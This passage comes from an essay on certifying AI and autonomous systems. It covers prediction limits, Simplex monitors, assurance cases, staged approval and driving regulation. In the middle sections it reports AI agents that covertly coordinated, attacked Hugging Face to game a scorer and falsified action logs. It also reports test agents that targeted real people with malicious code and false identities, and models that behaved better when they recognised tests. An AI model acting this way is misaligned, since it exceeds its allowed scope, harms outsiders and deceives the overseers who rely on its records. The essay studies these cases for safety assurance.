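The third step fails if the person uses a machine. A programmer who is not a chess master can learn a chess program's next move in advance by running a second copy on the current position, provided that both copies have the same settings and no randomness. Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* allows for this by saying that programmers give up the ability to predict exact moves "without machine aid". Assessors use machines all the time, so a limit on unaided people doesn't directly limit them. But a copy helps only when they know the inputs, and they cannot run an agent today on a website that someone will write next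 year. That obstacle comes from the open environment, so it would apply to a stupid agent too.

The conclusion that nobody can predict *every* decision also means only that each person will miss at least one. The proof doesn't show how many they will miss or whether those decisions matter. A beginner can often predict that a grandmaster will recapture a queen, and in tic-tac-toe a superintelligence has no better strategy than the one people already know.

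Yampolskiy accepts that people can still make better-than-chance statistical predictions, and can often predict a system's overall behaviour without knowing the intermediate steps. He cites the physicists Israeli and Goldenfeld, who studied processes that nobody can predict in detail without running them and found that some become predictable when observers ignore the small-scale details. He also quotes Michael Nielsen's suggestion that physical laws let us rule out some futures, however intelligent the machines in them are.

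Yampolskiy nevertheless concludes that unpredictability will always make "100% safe AI" impossible, though he allows that people can make AI safer. The proof does not support the claim of impossibility, because it concerns the prediction of individual actions. He would also have to show that nobody can establish safety without such predictions. The ACAS Xu proofs covered infinitely many encounters without anyone predicting which of them an aircraft would meet.

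### Bounding outcomes instead of predicting actions

A novice can know both that a chess program will win and that it will not leave the board. The belief that it will win depends on the program's goal and how well it plays. An essay on Read the Sequences makes a similar point about people, that believing Kasparov is the better player means predicting that the game will end in some position in which he has won. The belief that the program will not leave the board depends only on what the program can do, so it remains true even if the program has a bug or somebody has secretly set it to lose.

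Certifiers can make more use of the second kind of knowledge. Let $Q$ be all the actions open to the system and $G$ the set of acceptable results. If

$$\forall c \in F,\ \forall a \in Q,\ \forall w \in W:\; g(c,a,w) \in G$$

then the assessors don't have to know which action the system will choose, because every available action is acceptable. They can hardly ever show this for all the results they care about, but they may manage it for one kind of harm. The retailer with separate software that rejects refunds above €200 knows the largest single payment without understanding anything about the agent's reasoning.

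The philosophers Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, in an essay for an Open Philanthropy contest on AI, agree that safety does not require predicting every output. But they say someone must still predict whether the system's behaviour will tend to produce results in a target set, such as those in which it never lies to its operators. They consider this prediction problem more fundamental than giving a machine the right goals.

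They argue that knowing the agent's goal does not avoid the problem. If the goal is just a summary of how the system tends to behave, knowing it requires having already predicted the behaviour. If the goal is something the system learned in training, people may be mistaken about what it learned. They imagine a robot trained to find a red square in a labyrinth. If it had actually learned to prefer red floors, it might start painting the ground once it was released into the world with a supply of red paint. They also see no prospect of engineers writing a suitable goal directly into a highly capable system.

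This seems right about beliefs of the first kind, such as "the program will try to win". Deep Blue's programmers could rely on its goal because they had written the search for winning positions themselves. Developers of a language model can infer its goal only from training and test results.

Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that a reliable safety predictor may be impossible. They assume that no intelligent system can know the result of its deliberation with certainty before deliberating. If a simple procedure could predict that a system's decisions would be safe, a sufficiently intelligent system could run that procedure on itself and know the result in advance, which contradicts the assumption.

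The contradiction disappears when the prediction concerns what the system can do. A prisoner in a locked cell can be certain, without having thought about dinner, that he won't eat in a restaurant tonight. Similarly, an agent could work out that it will never pay a refund above €200 and still have to deliberate about every refund. Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also concede that their argument doesn't rule out probabilistic predictions, since people often know with high probability what they will decide. Regulators already accept residual risk, so a probability could be enough for them. But Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum want provable error margins on such predictions for any system that might have general intelligence, and they know of no reliable way to get them. That demand is reasonable and harder to answer than the argument about self-prediction.

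Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum have a further doubt about probabilistic prediction. A theorem by Conant and Ashby (1970) holds that every good controller of a system subject to random disturbances must contain a model of that system. They infer that an AI's controller might have to be as complex as the AI itself, and that its behaviour would need to be predicted too. This is a good reason not to rely on a second AI to steer the first. It has less force against simple barriers, since a fence can keep sheep in a field without a model of what they want, although the farmer needs to know how high they can jump.

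### Every restricted domain is part of the real world

For AI agents, too, the limits of $Q$ depend on what the agent can do. Arbital's *Almost all real-world domains are rich* lists ways to win a chess game without playing better chess, such as annoying the opponent, bribing the referees or switching pieces when nobody is looking. A program that can only output legal moves has none of these options, but someone has to check the software, cables and people involved to confirm that it is limited in this way. Even for tic-tac-toe, Yudkowsky adds the condition that the program has no way to turn its own circuits into a radio and recruit outside help.

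Most systems do not use options of this kind. Arbital's *Real-world domain* describes a standard robotic driver that may meet deer and burst tyres but always responds by steering, accelerating or braking. It contrasts this with a robotic driver that starts a hedge fund and pays a human to drive. A robotaxi is like the standard driver in that it operates in an open environment but has a narrow range of actions. When Waymo's cars blocked streets in ways that the company had not prepared for, they did it by stopping. A general-purpose agent that can write code and send messages has a much wider range of actions, so its assessors have less reason to trust a short list of what it might do.

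How far they should distrust the list depends partly on whether strong uncontainability is a realistic concern. *Strong uncontainability* gives two main arguments that it is. The first is that some domains, such as human psychology, are complicated and partly unknown, and people have often found surprising ways to exploit them. The second is that people in the 10th century could not have anticipated the methods of the 20th, though human brains were much the same. According to the entry, however, no agent can be strongly uncontainable in every domain, because tic-tac-toe on paper leaves nothing to discover.

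The historical argument shows that experts can be unaware of whole classes of strategy, but not that a particular agent knows something its assessors don't. The 20th century's advantage came from centuries of experiments by very many people. Assessors also understand some domains well enough to rule things out with confidence. Yampolskiy quotes the example of chemistry, which is so well understood that even an arbitrarily intelligent agent should be unable to turn lead into gold with ordinary reagents. Whether the agents companies now build have found anything beyond their assessors' understanding is an empirical question.

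### Circuits that used unplanned physics

One of the best examples comes from a process with no intelligence. In *An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics* (1996), Adrian Thompson of the University of Sussex described trying to get a small part of a reconfigurable chip, 100 logic cells, to distinguish a 1 kHz tone from a 10 kHz tone. A computer generated 50 random designs, tested each on the chip, kept and recombined the better ones with small random changes, and repeated this for thousands of generations.

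The final circuit distinguished the tones almost perfectly, though it had no clock to measure time. A few of its cells had no connection through which they could affect the output. When Thompson disabled them, the circuit worked less well, so they were apparently influencing the others through some physical effect that does not appear in a circuit diagram. The circuit's performance also deteriorated outside the temperature range in which it had evolved.

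Jon Bird and Paul Layzell reported a similar surprise in *The Evolved Radio* (2002). They were trying to evolve an oscillator, a circuit that produces a regular signal, and some of the circuits produced a suitable output by picking up radio signals from nearby computers. Like Yudkowsky's imaginary tic-tac-toe program, these circuits used a part of the world that their designers thought was outside the problem, although the program transmits signals and the circuits only received them.

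Thompson's circuit comes close to strong uncontainability, since an engineer who saw the diagram in advance would have dismissed the unconnected cells as irrelevant. Thompson left out the clock so that evolution could use the chip's physics, and he presumably expected odd designs, but he could hardly have predicted this one. The particular effects in both experiments seem to have been unforeseeable. Even so, ordinary aviation tests would probably have exposed both circuits without the testers having to guess the mechanism, because they vary the temperature and radio interference around any electronic equipment.

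### The Hugging Face attack

Recent AI agents have found unplanned strategies both in software and among people. In July 2026, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark that measures how well agents can exploit known software flaws. The agents were supposed to be isolated from one another. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 of them had discovered a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week. About 700 then joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

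METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, sent two of its staff and a contractor from Redwood Research to OpenAI for six days. They studied the messages and about 1,300 records of agents' actions and written reasoning. Because there was so much material, they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents. The counts are approximate because they describe the AI agents that helped with the analysis as often unreliable.

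Many of the agents involved had received tasks that were accidentally impossible. They looked for a way to make the automatic scorer pass them anyway, and attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how the scorer worked. They had already worked out how to produce correct answers for any task, but wrongly believed that the scorer would also check how they had obtained them. Their reasoning shows they recognised that the attack was outside the scope of their tasks.

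The agents communicated through a shared service that, as METR understands it, nobody had explicitly designed to isolate its users from one another. An ordinary security review could have found that weakness without predicting how agents would use it. Greenblatt (2026), the contractor from Redwood, mentions that OpenAI has since described agents using unsanctioned message boards in training from May onwards. If OpenAI knew this by July, it had direct warning that agents might communicate.

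The scale and organisation were harder to foresee. Cotra (2026), in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, lists five things she had misjudged when she began the investigation for METR. For example, she had supposed that a few agents had escaped separately to steal answers, and she had not expected agents to risk failing their own tasks to gain information for the group. These were mistakes about an event that had already happened, not failed forecasts. But if a specialist could misjudge the attack after hearing about it, few assessors would have described it beforehand.

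The agents also interfered with the evidence. About 7% of the records METR examined contained false entries, which made it look as though an agent had run a different command from the one it actually ran. All the false entries METR saw were small trials meant to fool the scorer, but people reviewing the tests would read the same records. Aviation's test procedures have had little reason to guard against this, because a stall warning cannot edit its own test report.

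### The UK institute's test runs

Two weeks after the attack, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found a similar problem in its own tests. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 runs in which seven models tried to solve challenges on simulated computer networks. In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, directed at real people and organisations.

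Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the out-of-bounds actions, in 9 of its 43 runs (about 21%). OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and used false identities to press a maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused. AISI found no evidence of resulting harm.

The 21% figure is a poor estimate of how often this would happen elsewhere. AISI had switched off the developers' misuse filters and deliberately left internet access open. In some runs, an error in the instructions made the task appear to have no legitimate solution, although agents also misbehaved in runs without this error. Most of the 19 actions belonged to one sustained line of activity, and later agents found and used accounts that an earlier one had left behind. The runs were therefore not independent of each other,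 so they did not meet a requirement of the usual formulas for failure rates.

Much of the behaviour was foreseeable, although AISI writes that it "did not anticipate" its extent and severity. The institute knew that internet access carried a risk, had judged the risk acceptable for earlier models, and did not revisit that judgement quickly enough as models improved. It had no monitoring designed to watch the runs as they happened. It also had not told the agents to leave outsiders alone, because such instructions had not previously seemed necessary.

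The strategies in both incidents were uncontainable only in the weak sense. Human attackers have used false identities and malicious code for decades, and any security specialist who heard the plans beforehand would have understood why they might work. It was unfamiliar for agents to choose these strategies without instruction and, at OpenAI, to pursue them in such numbers. Assessors could have prepared by listing effects, such as "the agent contacts someone outside the test", without guessing how the agent would bring them about. Neither incident is evidence that today's agents use principles that experts would not recognise, though strategies based on such principles would also be the hardest to notice.

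### Models that recognise a test

Testers can look for unforeseen strategies only if the system behaves in the test as it would in use. In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (September 2025), Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues, from OpenAI and the testing organisation Apollo Research, studied covert actions such as deliberately withholding or distorting relevant information. They trained two OpenAI models to reason about rules against such behaviour. Across 26 evaluations, the rate of covert actions by one of them, o3, fell from 13% to 0.4%.

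But the models often wrote in their reasoning that they were probably being tested. Schoen and colleagues found causal evidence that this awareness made covert actions rarer and its absence made them more common, so they could not rule out that part of the improvement came from the models recognising the tests.

A simple formula shows how much this could matter. If a model recognises a fraction $q$ of the tests, and acts covertly at rate $r_1$ when it does and $r_0$ when it does not, the testers observe

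$$r_{\text{test}} = q\,r_1 + (1-q)\,r_0$$

Suppose the system recognises 80% of the tests and never acts covertly in those. An observed rate of 0.4% would then mean that it acts covertly in 2% of the tests it does not recognise. More tests of the same kind would measure the 0.4% more precisely without revealing the 2%.

Regulators had reason to expect something like this. In 2015, American authorities revealed that Volkswagen had programmed diesel cars to recognise emissions tests and to run their full emissions controls only during them. On the road, some emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. Investigators could look for the code that Volkswagen's engineers had written, but nobody wrote a comparable instruction for the language models, whose ability to recognise tests seems to have come from training.

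Recognising a test can also make a system look more dangerous than it is. AISI cannot say when its agents understood that they were acting in the real world, or how far they believed they were in a fictional exercise, and its analysis so far has given mixed results. An agent that thought the maintainer was part of the exercise might have behaved better towards someone it knew was real.

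## Certificates with stated limits, run-time monitors and assurance cases

A payment limit works whether or not an AI agent recognises that someone is testing it. Engineers and regulators have found several other ways to make narrower claims than the clause and support them better. Each claim weakens at least one of the clause's four parts: the stated intention $I$, the foreseeable set $F$, the evidence for "every", and the fixed design $s$.

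### The Simplex architecture

The computer scientist Lui Sha's Simplex architecture gives an aircraft two controllers. The operator prefers the main controller, which may be a neural network or an adaptive controller, but nobody has to trust it. The fallback is a simple controller that engineers have certified in the usual way. A run-time monitor, a separate component that checks the system in use, switches control to the fallback when the aircraft reaches the edge of a safe envelope.

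The envelope has to be smaller than the region in which the aircraft is safe, because the fallback needs room to recover. Suppose that a drone flies at up to 20 metres per second and must not cross an airport boundary. The fallback needs half a second to take over and can then brake at 4 metres per second squared. The monitor checks the drone's position ten times a second. At full speed towards the boundary, the drone could need

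$$20 \times 0.1 + 20 \times 0.5 + \frac{20^2}{2 \times 4} = 2 + 10 + 50 = 62 \text{ metres}$$

to stop, so the monitor must hand over by then. For an aircraft's stability, the monitor can watch a Lyapunov function, the energy-like quantity that engineers use in stability proofs, and act when it rises too high. Rushby compares this limit to a guardrail.

The engineers now have to show only that the monitor $m$ and the fallback $b$ work. If $S$ is the set of safe behaviours, they claim

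$$\forall u,\ \forall c \in F:\; B\big((u,m,b),\,c\big) \in S$$

where $u$ can be any main controller at all. Part of the design no longer has to stay fixed, since the operator may retrain $u$ or let it learn. In return, the claim gives up most of the intention. A drone that hovers over the depot all day is in $S$, although nobody would say that it performs as intended.

The list of foreseeable conditions also becomes easier to write. It only has to cover what affects braking and position, not everything that might cause a neural network to make an error. Engineers still need the list, because a tailwind stronger than they assumed would carry the drone over the boundary.

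Rushby expects the arrangement to make certification cheaper when an adaptive controller fine-tunes the aircraft. Conventional flight control often needs as many as 30 sets of gains for different speeds, altitudes and weights, and engineers have to certify each set and the transitions between them. The fallback could use far fewer because it only has to keep the aircraft safe. After severe damage, however, the fallback may be useless, and the guardrail would have to be removed automatically or by the pilot. Rushby thinks that nobody could certify an automatic switch and that pilots would never use a manual one.

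### Multiplying a failure rate by a doubt

Two ordinary programs do not fail independently, so engineers cannot multiply their failure rates. *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems* (Littlewood and Rushby, 2012) showed that engineers can multiply probabilities when one program is so simple that it might have no relevant faults.

In the basic case, either channel can bring the system to a safe state. Let $p_A$ be the probability that the complicated channel fails on a randomly chosen demand. Let $p_B$ be the probability that the simple channel is imperfect, meaning that it contains a fault that would ever make it fail in a critical way. Assume pessimistically that an imperfect simple channel fails whenever the complicated one does. Then

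$$P(\text{system fails}) \le p_A \times p_B$$

If the main channel fails once in 10,000 demands and the monitor has a one-in-1,000 chance of being imperfect, the system fails at most once in 10 million demands:

$$10^{-4} \times 10^{-3} = 10^{-7}$$

The multiplication is valid because $p_B$ does not depend on the demand. A hard demand makes every program more likely to fail, but it cannot introduce a fault into a fault-free monitor. The result is a probability per demand, so engineers must know how often demands arise to convert it to an hourly rate. At one demand per 100 flight hours, the system would meet aviation's limit of one catastrophic failure in a billion hours.

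The idea came from Littlewood's work in the early 1990s on Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station. Its main protection system has about 100,000 lines of code, and the regulator required it to fail no more than once in 1,000 demands. A much simpler hard-wired system can also shut down the reactor. If assessors had accepted a one-in-1,000 chance that the simple system contained a design fault, the bound for the two systems together would have been one failure in a million demands.

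The probability that a monitor is imperfect is hard to justify. Littlewood and Rushby suggest evidence such as a formal specification, a proof that the software meets it and tests without failure. *A Safety-Case Approach For Certifying Adaptive Systems* (Rushby, 2009) explains the probability as the proportion of a large number of similarly designed components that would ever fail. Under Littlewood and Strigini's rule for someone who starts with no prior knowledge, 998 faultless monitors in a row would be needed to support a one-in-1,000 probability that the next one is faulty. Nobody has a record of thousands of such monitors, so in practice the figure is an expert judgement.

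The assessors may also be wrong about both channels for the same reason. Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues, in *Modelling the probability of failure on demand (pfd) of a 1-out-of-2 system*, work on this remaining difficulty, that an assessor's beliefs about the two numbers are not independent. One way to allow for it is to add a term $C$ for the probability that a shared mistake defeats both channels, such as a misunderstanding of the hazard:

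$$P(\text{system fails}) \le C + P_A P_B$$

Here $P_A$ and $P_B$ are the assessors' estimates with the shared mistake set aside. If they think such a mistake has even a one-in-100,000 chance of existing, the bound becomes about one in 100,000, and the monitor no longer appears to improve on that figure a hundredfold. To keep the bound near one in 10 million, they have to be at least 99.99999% sure that no shared mistake exists.

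### The cost of a false alarm

A monitor can also act when it should not. On 12 May 1997, the pilots of an American Airlines Airbus A300 were recovering from a violent upset when the flight displays reset, leaving them without their instruments. A built-in check had treated a roll rate above 40 degrees per second as implausible, but the reading was correct.

Rushby gives a formula for a monitor that switches an aircraft into an emergency adaptive mode:

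$$\text{risk} \le f\,c_1\,(C + P_A P_B) + (1-f)\,c_2\,P_{B2}$$

The emergency mode is necessary on a fraction $f$ of flights. Failing to switch when necessary causes a loss $c_1$, switching needlessly causes a loss $c_2$, and $P_{B2}$ is the probability that the monitor has a fault that could trigger the mode needlessly. Suppose that one flight in a million needs the mode, that either mistake destroys the aircraft, and that $P_{B2}$ is one in 1,000. Needless switching then contributes up to one lost aircraft per 1,000 flights to the bound, while the emergencies themselves would have destroyed only one per million flights. The first figure is very pessimistic, because a flawed monitor would have to trigger the mode on every flight to reach it. The example still shows why a device for rare emergencies must almost never act by mistake.

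With Simplex, a false alarm does less harm because the monitor switches control to a controller that engineers trust. The drone stops short of the airport and its parcel arrives late. A car that brakes hard on a motorway for no reason is more dangerous, so its monitor has to avoid false alarms as well as missed hazards.

### Guards that have to see

The drone's monitor can take its position from a conventional navigation system. A car's monitor has to know where the pedestrians are, and engineers usually need machine learning to find them. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, distinguish guards that engineers can assure in the conventional way from guards that themselves depend on learned components. They go through eight architectures, which differ mainly in what the guard relies on:

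| Arrangement | Can engineers assure it? | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Learned perception and control, without a guard | No | Nothing catches the errors |
| A conventional guard that uses the main system's learned perception | No | It cannot react to a pedestrian whom the perception missed |
| The same guard, with several different perception systems contributing to one picture | Weakly | The systems may fail together in a hard situation |
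| A conventional guard with its own simple sensing | Yes | Its interventions may be crude or too frequent |
| The simple guard as a last resort, behind a guard that uses learned perception | Yes | The simple guard must still cover every important hazard |

The fatal crash of an Uber test car in Arizona in March 2018 illustrates the problem with shared perception. The car's sensors detected a woman walking with a bicycle 5.6 seconds before the impact. The system then classified her at different times as a vehicle, a bicycle, something else or unknown, and never established where she was heading. Even a perfectly programmed guard would have had no path to check if it had relied on the same perception data.

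A simple automatic brake with its own radar avoids this dependence, but it covers only some collisions. Bloomfield and Rushby cite an American study that sorted 5.9 million crashes into 37 categories, and tests in which existing emergency brakes did nothing to prevent sideways collisions at junctions. Even a guard that prevents every collision may leave other hazards, such as a robotaxi blocking a fire engine.

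The layers can complement one another. For example, the main system might classify an object as a cardboard box and plan to drive over it, while the emergency brake detects only an obstruction and stops the car abruptly. An intermediate safety system that also detected an obstruction could change lanes before the brake had to act. Nuclear plants similarly use a control system, a limitation system that keeps the plant within a safe range, and an emergency shutdown. Only the shutdown has to be highly assured, and the other layers make it rarely necessary.

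Bloomfield and Rushby would also divide driving into small "micro-ODDs", each with its own simple guard. Radar and emergency braking might suit slow traffic, while a motorway needs longer-range sensing. A detector has to choose the right guard, and the detector also needs assurance. They think choosing the guard may be easy enough to do without machine learning, or with learned components that deserve some trust, but that remains to be shown for ordinary roads.

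Guards for AI agents divide in the same way. Engineers can assure a program that rejects refunds above €200. A program that checks an agent's reasoning for signs of deception needs its own language model, so nobody can plausibly call it perfect. The agent may also work against the monitor, which makes a claim of perfection harder to defend because the monitor must withstand deliberate deception and be protected from tampering by the agent. Littlewood and Rushby's bound still holds in this case because it already assumes that a flawed monitor misses every failure.

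A run-time monitor also depends on the system having a safe fallback. Without one, the monitor can only report the danger. A failing train can usually stop without leaving its passengers worse off. An aircraft has to keep flying, and driverless cars can block streets if many of them stop at once, as happened in San Francisco.

### An assurance case for one shuttle function

A monitor covers one property at a time. Someone still has to explain why the chosen properties are the right ones and why the monitor, the fallback and everything else together make the system safe enough. An assurance case gives that explanation as a structured argument, with evidence and stated assumptions, that the system is acceptably safe for a given use.

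Ordinary standards specify which evidence applicants must produce but usually leave the argument implicit. Rushby notes that this makes it hard to tell whether the evidence achieves its purpose. An assurance case makes the argument explicit so that independent assessors can criticise it. By 2009, British air traffic management and defence rules called for such arguments.

The University of York's guidance on autonomous systems in complex environments (SACE, 2022) divides the work into eight stages, from describing the operating context to verifying the finished system. Separate stages cover component failures and operation outside that context. Below is a much shortened argument of this kind for a driverless shuttle at a pedestrian crossing, with invented figures and evidence.

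- **Main claim:** on its approved route, the shuttle's risk of hitting someone at the crossing is acceptably low.
  - **Context:** the description covers the people, traffic and weather at the crossing. *Evidence:* a year of camera counts and local accident records.
  - **Hazardous scenarios:** the engineers have found the important ways in which a person could come to harm, such as a child stepping out from behind a van. *Evidence:* a hazard analysis that outsiders have reviewed.
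  - **Safe operating concept:** the shuttle approaches at no more than 15 km/h, and more slowly if something hides the pavement. *Evidence:* a calculation that it can stop from 15 km/h in about 5 metres.
  - **Requirements and design:** the sensors detect a person at 12 metres in at least 99.9% of approaches. *Evidence:* 3,000 representative approaches without a miss.
  - **Failures:** the shuttle brakes if a sensor stops working. *Evidence:* a fault tree and tests with disconnected sensors.
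  - **Outside the context:** the shuttle recognises thick fog, pulls in at the nearest stop and calls for help. *Evidence:* tests of the visibility sensor.

An assessor can challenge any of these points. If all 3,000 approaches involved adults in daylight, they provide little evidence about children at dusk. The assessor can also argue that the six smaller claims are not enough to support the main one, perhaps because none of them covers ice on the road.

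The assurance case gives reasons to accept that the shuttle is safe enough, but it does not establish how the shuttle will behave in every condition. Some doubt also remains about each claim, and the doubts add up. If assessors are 95% sure of each of the six claims, and the claims are independent, they can be only $0.95^6 \approx 74\%$ sure that all six hold.

AI researchers have begun to borrow the method. AISI asks for a precise claim of what "safe" means, evidence, and an argument that links the two. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) adds the scope within which the case holds, which plays the same role for an AI model as the route does for the shuttle. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) also includes scope, describing a safety case as an argument about deployment in a given context.

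### Do assurance cases invite people to fool themselves?

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, has argued since at least 2011 that assurance cases encourage confirmation bias. If managers ask a team to argue that a system is safe, the team will tend to look for evidence that it is and explain away evidence that it isn't. Leveson would rather have engineers try to show that the system is unsafe, as they do in a good hazard analysis.

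The best-known example supporting her argument is the Royal Air Force's Nimrod. In September 2006, a Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refuelling in the air, and all 14 people on board died. Its safety case had been completed the year before. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review (2009) found that the people who prepared it had missed the danger, partly because they assumed that an aircraft with 30 years of service was safe anyway. They had also left many of the hazards they did identify unresolved.

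Defenders reply that a good case should include the objections. Bloomfield and Rushby want critics to examine the argument and its writers to keep working on it until no credible new information would overturn it. For the shuttle, a critic might record the concern that a parked van hides small children until the shuttle is 4 metres from them. The writers would then have to lower the speed, remove the parking space or show that the concern is mistaken. Haddon-Cave also kept the method, but proposed calling the documents "risk cases" so that nobody would start by assuming the system was safe.

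This reply is sound but incomplete. Dropping the explicit argument would not remove the bias, because a team that follows a checklist can also assume that its product is safe, and outsiders then have less to attack. But the remedy needs independent critics with enough time, and the format does not provide them. Rushby concedes that prescriptive standards such as DO-178B at least set a minimum, and reports that the software researcher John Knight found flaws in several example cases.

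A mistake in the argument can also spread to the monitor. Engineers can write the safety argument as

$$A_1, \ldots, A_n, S \vdash C$$

meaning that the system $S$ satisfies the claim $C$ if the assumptions $A_1$ to $A_n$ hold. (In this formula, $S$ and $C$ no longer stand for the safe behaviours and the shared mistake.) Rushby recommends monitoring the assumptions, because software may go on meeting its detailed requirements even when the whole system is in trouble. If the argument omits an important assumption, the monitor will faithfully check the others. He thinks this is the likeliest way for a formally verified monitor to be imperfect.

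### Approval in stages

Both methods can support a single decision before the system enters use. Another approach is to approve limited use, observe the results and then approve wider use. Bakirtzis, Carr and colleagues (2022), in *Dynamic Certification for Autonomous Systems*, propose certifying specific pairs of use and context, and revising the list of permitted pairs as evidence arrives. They compare this to drug regulation, in which a medicine moves from small supervised trials to general use.

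Testing would take place in three stages, and a system could move back as well as forward:

1. In early-phase testing, engineers use models and the laboratory to work out where the system might fail, while changes to the design are still cheap.
2. In transitional testing, they take it into the real world under close control and deliberately put it in difficult situations.
3. In confirmatory testing, ordinary users operate it in the permitted pairs, under monitoring that becomes lighter as the evidence improves.

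Their example is a delivery drone that has to land at once if it loses its radio connection. It might land on a delivery robot. Suppose, with invented figures, that the drone loses its connection on one suburban flight in 1,000 and one city flight in 20, and that a robot is underneath 2% of the time. The chance of a dangerous landing is then

$$0.001 \times 0.02 = 0.002\% \qquad\text{or}\qquad 0.05 \times 0.02 = 0.1\%$$

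per flight. If the regulator allows 0.01%, it can approve deliveries in the suburb but not in the city. The developer may get the city approved later by making the drone land only on rooftops, where no robots go.

The approach starts with a small $F$, enlarges it, and lets $s$ change between decisions. It also gives regulators a chance to discover unlisted conditions before many people are exposed to them. Bakirtzis and colleagues say that nobody can make autonomous systems completely safe all the time.

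Bloomfield and Rushby describe an argument called bootstrapping, in which a short period without failures can appear to justify a much longer period of use. Assessors start with 95% confidence that a conventionally assured system has no faults. After $n$ hours without a failure, they can expect another $10n$ hours without one. A new aircraft type that needs to fly safely for 100,000 hours in its first year would need only 10,000 hours of failure-free tests, and the first year's record would support the second year of use.

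The tests add surprisingly little here. A 95% chance that the system has no faults already means at least a 95% chance that it will run for any length of time without failing. The $n$ hours of testing raise that minimum to only about 96% for the next $10n$ hours. Bloomfield and Rushby think that nobody can yet justify strong confidence that a system with learned components has no faults, so this argument cannot be used for such a system.

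Philip Koopman accepts bootstrapping when there are good reasons for the initial confidence, but points out that early users bear a greater risk. Bloomfield and Rushby consider this ethical if the risk is tolerable from the start. Unlike volunteers in a drug trial, however, pedestrians near a new robotaxi usually haven't agreed to take part.

### Licences, and systems that check their own certificates

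Tate, Grier and colleagues at the Institute for Defense Analyses, which advises the US Department of Defense, proposed evidence-based licensure for autonomous systems that adapt. They modelled it on how people are licensed. A new pilot may fly certain aircraft in certain conditions, and gains further permissions with experience. A machine's licence would likewise cover particular tasks in particular conditions, and would depend on evidence gathered throughout development, testing and use.

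This suits a system whose design changes, because examiners already license people who keep learning. But a fault in a driverless car's software affects the whole fleet, while a human driver's bad habit affects one car. An update can also amount to a sudden change of driver, so the licence needs rules about which changes cancel it. Predetermined change control plans for medical software are one attempt to write such rules.

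The most ambitious version would let the system revise its own permissions. In *Verifiable Self-Certifying Autonomous Systems* (2018), Fisher, Collins and colleagues note that a system and its surroundings will change after certification. They outline an architecture in which the system checks during operation whether it still meets the regulator's requirements. For example, an inspection robot with a weakened motor might calculate that it can no longer hold its position in a strong wind, and avoid working near people until the wind drops.

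This is not certification in the usual sense, because the robot makes the finding itself. The authority would have to approve the checking procedure beforehand, and the robot would apply it. The arrangement is easiest to defend when the robot can only give up permissions. If it could also grant itself new ones, a mistake in the procedure would make it more active and more dangerous.

Developers already do something more modest with safety performance indicators, which measure whether the claims in an assurance case hold during use. For example, a car might have to stay at least one metre from pedestrians. If one car comes closer unusually often, even without hitting anyone, it may have a dirty sensor. If the whole fleet does, the safety argument is probably wrong. UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products, has extensive requirements for such indicators.

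### What authorities now sign for

On 24 June 2026, a United Nations forum for vehicle regulation adopted the first global rules for fully automated driving systems. The Korea Herald's *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars* reports that manufacturers must provide evidence that their system "poses no unreasonable risk". They must also have their safety management audited, meet credibility criteria for their tests, record safety data and monitor the vehicles continuously. The rules do not cover assisted driving systems, which need a human driver.

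WAM's *New global rules clear road for driverless vehicles* (2026) adds that the system must drive at least as well as a competent human driver. The rules therefore combine an argued case, much like York's, with tests and post-approval surveillance. They do not require a manufacturer to show that the vehicle works as intended in every foreseeable condition.

The forum adopted identical rules in two votes. Under a 1958 agreement with 62 parties, countries that apply the rules accept each other's vehicle approvals. The United States, Canada and China belong only to a 1998 agreement without this mutual recognition, and their votes alone do not change national law. WAM reported in June that the rules would take effect in roughly a month, but the secretary of the responsible working party told AFP that he expected January 2027. The later date fits the 1958 agreement, which normally allows at least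 six months for objections.

In the United Kingdom, the Automated Vehicles Act became law in May 2024. Its self-driving test requires a vehicle to be able to travel autonomously, "safely and legally", without anyone watching the road in case they need to intervene. "Safely" means to an acceptably safe standard, and "legally" means with an acceptably low risk of a traffic infraction. Ministers must publish safety principles designed to make authorised vehicles at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers" and to make Britain's roads safer overall than they would be without such vehicles.

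Much of the Act depends on further regulations. In 2025 the government brought forward its plans for passenger pilots, but it still expected the full system to take effect only in the second half of 2027. Once the system is in force, the authority will be able to suspend or withdraw an authorisation.

The British standard of a "careful and competent" driver is stricter than the average driver. The average includes careless drivers, such as the drunk drivers involved in about three in ten road deaths in the United States. Waymo's safety statistics compare its cars with the average of all human driving, so they would not be enough to show that the cars meet the British standard. Someone would first have to work out how often careful and competent drivers crash.

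No comparable authority signs off on frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models. On 28 September 2026, OpenAI proposed in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* requiring developers to have structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns from rewards for its actions. Ideally, the documentation would amount to a safety case, but OpenAI calls this an "aspirational north star" and admits that matching the rigour of aviation or nuclear power is difficult.

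*How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, in The Indian Express, points out that OpenAI's proposal covers training but not deployment. It recommends tamper-proof records of what agents do, which would make false entries like those in the Hugging Face attack easier to detect. Several senior managers would review each case, and any of them could veto the run, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*. If nobody acknowledged an urgent safety alert in time, the run would pause automatically, which is a much better fallback for a training run than for a car in traffic.

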